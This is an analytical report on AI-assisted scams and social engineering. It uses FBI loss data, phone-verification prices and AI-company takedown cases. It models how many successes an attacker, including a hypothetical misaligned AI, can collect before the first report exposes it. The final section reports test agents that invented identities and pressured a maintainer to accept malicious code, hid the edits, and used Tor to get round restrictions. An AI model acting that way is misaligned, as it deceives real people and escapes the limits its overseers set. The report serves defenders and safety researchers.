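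The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. It recorded 22,364 that year, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, and business email compromise for only $30 million.

These numbers could be too low or too high. Victims often can't tell that AI wrote a message, and the FBI thinks many don't realise how much AI is involved. But PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes the complaints only as having "contained references to artificial intelligence". Someone who put money into a fake AI trading program might mention AI even if a person wrote every message.

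Other American totals add little independent evidence. The Federal Trade Commission counted $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion, but the two totals may overlap because the same victim can complain to both agencies.

The Consumer Federation of America gives a much larger estimate, putting the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation started from the FBI's data and seems to have multiplied every figure by about 7.1. Its estimates for total losses and cryptocurrency losses are both larger than the FBI's by that ratio, and its estimate for AI-related losses very nearly is. Its estimated rise of 25.8% therefore repeats the increase in the FBI's figures.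 A constant multiplier would not reflect any change since 2022 in the share of victims who report their losses.

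## How many successes an attacker can collect before exposure

An attacker who splits one large campaign into thousands of small ones could achieve many of the successes that pooled defences would otherwise prevent, as long as nobody can link the small campaigns.

### Keeping the parts of a campaign separate

Besides different wording, each part needs its own accounts, phone numbers, internet addresses, web hosting and ways to receive money. Most attackers still reuse some of these, as Cofense's data on phishing links suggested.

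Attackers can be careless about reusing fake identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, probably in Cambodia, that posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money people had lost to earlier frauds. The scammers sometimes used the same invented lawyer at several firms, so anyone who had exposed one firm could search for its lawyers' names and find others.

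Operators' habits can also expose their accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns with political rather than financial aims. In one, the operators planned backup accounts and kept their accounts' activity separate so that platforms would not notice the coordination. In the other, OpenAI linked two groups of accounts on X partly because both had quoted the same post within a few hours. All the accounts involved were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

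An attacker who splits a campaign into more groups has more chances to make a mistake that exposes all of them. Suppose he writes to a million people in 20,000 groups of 50, and each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing such a mistake. He has a 14% chance of avoiding every such mistake. With 1,000 groups he would have a 90% chance, but each group would contain 1,000 messages, so a single report could stop far more of them.

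AI can do some of the work of keeping attack campaigns separate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose automated workflows registered domains, set up its phishing email servers, and rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic argues that this could let attackers get round new detections faster than defenders can produce them. However, Anthropic identified only a little over 20 target organisations, so the case can't show whether such a system could keep thousands of campaigns separate. A program that sets up every server the same way may also leave the same traces on each.

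### The price of a new identity

Most online platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and a grey market sells these codes to people who want many accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, presents the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

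| Country | Price per code | Platform | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Whether they are trivial for mass fraud depends on the platform. With the Braunschweig click rate, the middle conversion rate and $136 per victim, a delivered message earns about 33 cents. If chat messages did as well as those emails, an attacker would recover the price of an Instagram account by reaching one person, but would have to reach four people from a WhatsApp account before the platform closed it. Using a separate WhatsApp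 account for each of a million targets would cost about a million dollars and lose money.

The price of a code also doesn't account for failed attempts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another over 90%. At 21%, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account on average, and some platforms ban the internet address behind a failed registration.

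Much of the gap comes from the kind of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap because companies sell them to businesses by the thousand, but they often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms refuse them. A number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's, but supplying many of them takes a large bank of phones. Attackers therefore pay extra for numbers that platforms can't easily link. Even these numbers may be shared, since vendors recoup the cost of one SIM card by selling verification codes from it for hundreds of platforms. A platform that sees the number once has no reason to suspect it, but several platforms could discover the reuse by comparing records.

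Buying in bulk may also push prices up. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns wanted local numbers. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where buyers can easily use an account from one country in another. But vendors had millions of codes in stock for the US and UK, so one fraudster's order might not move the price much.

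An old proposal to fight spam would put a small charge on each message, and Herley suggests considering it for other scalable attacks. The price of a fake account works as such a charge, and governments can influence it. Japan's average price is 19 times that of the United States, and the Cambridge researchers attribute high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors suspended sales of Russian codes but kept selling codes for other countries. A country's rules therefore do little to protect its citizens on platforms where foreign accounts can reach them.

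### What AI companies notice

An attacker who splits a campaign across many accounts may still send all his requests to one AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent investment group on WhatsApp where targets saw half a dozen members chatting, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so it appeared in OpenAI's records as one request.

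Operators also reveal themselves when they use AI for administrative tasks. In the Cambodian romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait", some users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The operation used an AI chatbot to greet people who clicked on its social media ads, then passed them to a mix of automated and human correspondents on Telegram. Judging by their messages, the scammers appeared to deal with hundreds of targets at a time and take thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

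OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including scam operations that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In August 2026, it banned the accounts of a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The misuse Anthropic (2025) found includes a romance-scam bot and a service for creating synthetic identities, and its 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps.

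Closing accounts often doesn't end an operation. According to OpenAI, scammers very often try to restart with some changes to their behaviour. When WhatsApp banned the investment groups, the operators wrote messages blaming a competitor for false reports. OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, share information about such groups, so a ban by one can help the other. But these are selected cases, and nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how many operations the companies missed.

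An attacker can avoid this monitoring by downloading an open-weight model and running it on his own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did. A Chinese law-enforcement operation also appears to have used locally deployed models, according to reports that one of its members asked ChatGPT to edit. When ChatGPT refused to help him plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operation apparently went ahead without it. The AI company can't see how a self-hosted model is used, but phone companies, platforms, banks and the people who receive the messages can still notice the attack.

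### When one report is ruinous

Exposure is only a setback for a criminal who restarts after every ban, but it could be ruinous for a spy whose access depends on nobody looking for him, or for an AI system whose developers would shut it down. The reporting model can cover such cases if the first report ends everything the attacker is doing, rather than a single campaign.

In that model, the chance of one success before the first report is p/(p + r), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and r the chance that someone reports it. For an attacker who can keep trying, the chance of collecting s successes before the first report is therefore

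(p / (p + r))^s

The table applies the formula to the rates from two field studies of generic phishing emails and to three invented cases.

| Success rate and reporting rate | Chance of 1 success | Chance of 10 | Chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.67% and 9.4% (Lain and colleagues) | 38% | 0.006% | practically none |
| 12.47% and 5.62% (Hydari and colleagues) | 69% | 2.4% | practically none |
| Equal rates | 50% | 0.1% | practically none |
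| 50% and 5% | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 50% and 0.5% | 99% | 91% | 37% |

To have an even chance of collecting s successes before exposure, an attacker must average about 1.44 · s successes per report. This ratio rises in proportion to the number of successes he wants, from roughly 14 per report for ten successes to 144 for a hundred.

These numbers are only an illustration. The calculation assumes that attempts are sequential and independent, that p and r stay constant, that the first report stops the attacker immediately, and that people he has deceived never report him later. The two field studies also counted clicks, and such an attacker might want much more cooperation than a click.

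The last assumption especially favors an attacker who needs continuing help. Suppose he has recruited 100 people and each has a 0.1% chance per month of telling someone who can stop him. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is 30%, compared with 99% for a single helper.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, runs a greater risk of exposure the more successes it needs. If it needs only one stolen password to reach another computer, a few attempts may be enough, and even ordinary phishing has a fair chance of succeeding before anyone reports it. If its plan requires many human helpers, each person it approaches could expose it.

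Such an AI would not face the profit limit that Herley places on criminals. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* makes the related point that someone who attacks people en masse faces the combined effort of all his targets, so one weak target isn't enough to make the attack profitable. The AI could ignore that constraint too. Herley writes that an attacker who wants access for its own sake often succeeds as soon as he gets in, and leaves open which targets are most at risk from such attackers.

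Herley also exempts high-assurance settings from his argument that defenders can neglect unprofitable attacks. In those settings, he accepts the traditional rule that a defender should try to block every attack, because the asset may be valuable enough to justify almost any effort to get it. A company protecting the files of a powerful AI model, for instance, can't count much on the poor returns from ordinary phishing to deter attackers. But attackers who don't need to make a profit still risk exposure, and one with a single irreplaceable position to protect may have to be more cautious than a criminal with many accounts.

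Helpers who don't know what they are helping with could weaken this constraint. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a Russian front organisation that hired local people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports. OpenAI exposed the organisation in October 2026. The evidence suggests that the local staff worked in good faith and did not know who employed them. Such helpers have little to report, so r could stay very low even with a large staff.

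The operation's managers gave it away instead, by using ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut "helped get them caught", according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A research job is also much easier to pass off as innocent than a request to hand over a password or install unknown software. An AI could recruit unwitting helpers for research and still struggle to find people who would comply with those requests.

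### What could change the odds

Assuming that a report stops the attacker at once is too favourable to defenders. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Oest and colleagues found that phishing attacks on the public took about three times as long to detect, on average. An employer can react much sooner, but an attacker who needs only one password may finish before the first report has any effect.

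The attacker could also approach everyone at once, so that reports arrive after people have already complied. This works better for theft than for recruitment, because the attacker keeps the stolen files even after being reported. Recruits are useful for what they do later, and a report on the second day can still prevent most of that work.

Much stronger persuasion would help an attacker by raising the share of targets who comply (p) and lowering the share who report the attempt (r), and AI has already outperformed expert persuaders in long text conversations. But p can't exceed 100%. Starting from p = 50% and r = 5%, raising p to 95% increases the chance of ten successes before exposure from 39% to 60%, while cutting r to 0.5% increases it to 91%. Persuasion trials usually measure how many people agree, so they provide little evidence about how many of the others become suspicious enough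 to tell someone, which matters more here.

Private messaging probably also lowers the reporting rate. Scammers routinely move targets from public ads to end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp. The company behind such a service can't read messages to compare them, so it has to rely on users' reports and on signals such as account and group behavior. WhatsApp still banned the fraudulent investment groups, but a service that can't compare messages has fewer ways to link one group to another.

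OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. But one request from a scammer can produce a text for thousands of people, while one question from a target usually protects only that person. OpenAI could make these questions more useful by pooling them. It found people asking about the scam in every scam operation it disrupted for its 2025 report, so a suspicious target's question could lead investigators to the scammers' own accounts.

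A report helps stop an attack only if somebody connects it with the rest of the attack. Telling a colleague about a strange message, or clicking a report button that nobody monitors, isn't enough. If only one report in ten reaches someone who understands it, the effective reporting rate r falls by nine tenths. For an attacker whose success and reporting rates were equal before that reduction, the chance of ten successes before exposure rises from 0.1% to 39%, even though the success rate hasn't changed.

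### AI agents that invented people

In July 2026, AI agents tried social engineering on real people without being asked to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on breaking into two simulated computer networks. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 test runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

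In the most serious attempt, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

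The case shows that a current model can turn to fake identities on its own when they seem useful for a task. It can't be used to estimate p, because even an attacker who succeeds nine times in ten fails with the tenth person. The ten runs also aren't independent, because agents left accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the activity came from a sustained effort by one agent.

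The conditions were also unusual. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits. Some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain their behaviour. It is also unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026). An agent that thought it was in an exercise would have had little reason to fear exposure, so its behaviour would be poor evidence of how careful an AI would be when trying to stay hidden.

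AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on people being vigilant. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which contained it.

AISI learned of the activity from unusual network traffic, not from that person's suspicion or the maintainer's refusal. The agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. AISI's security monitoring detected the traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It is now building monitoring that can flag or block unsanctioned actions while a test is running.
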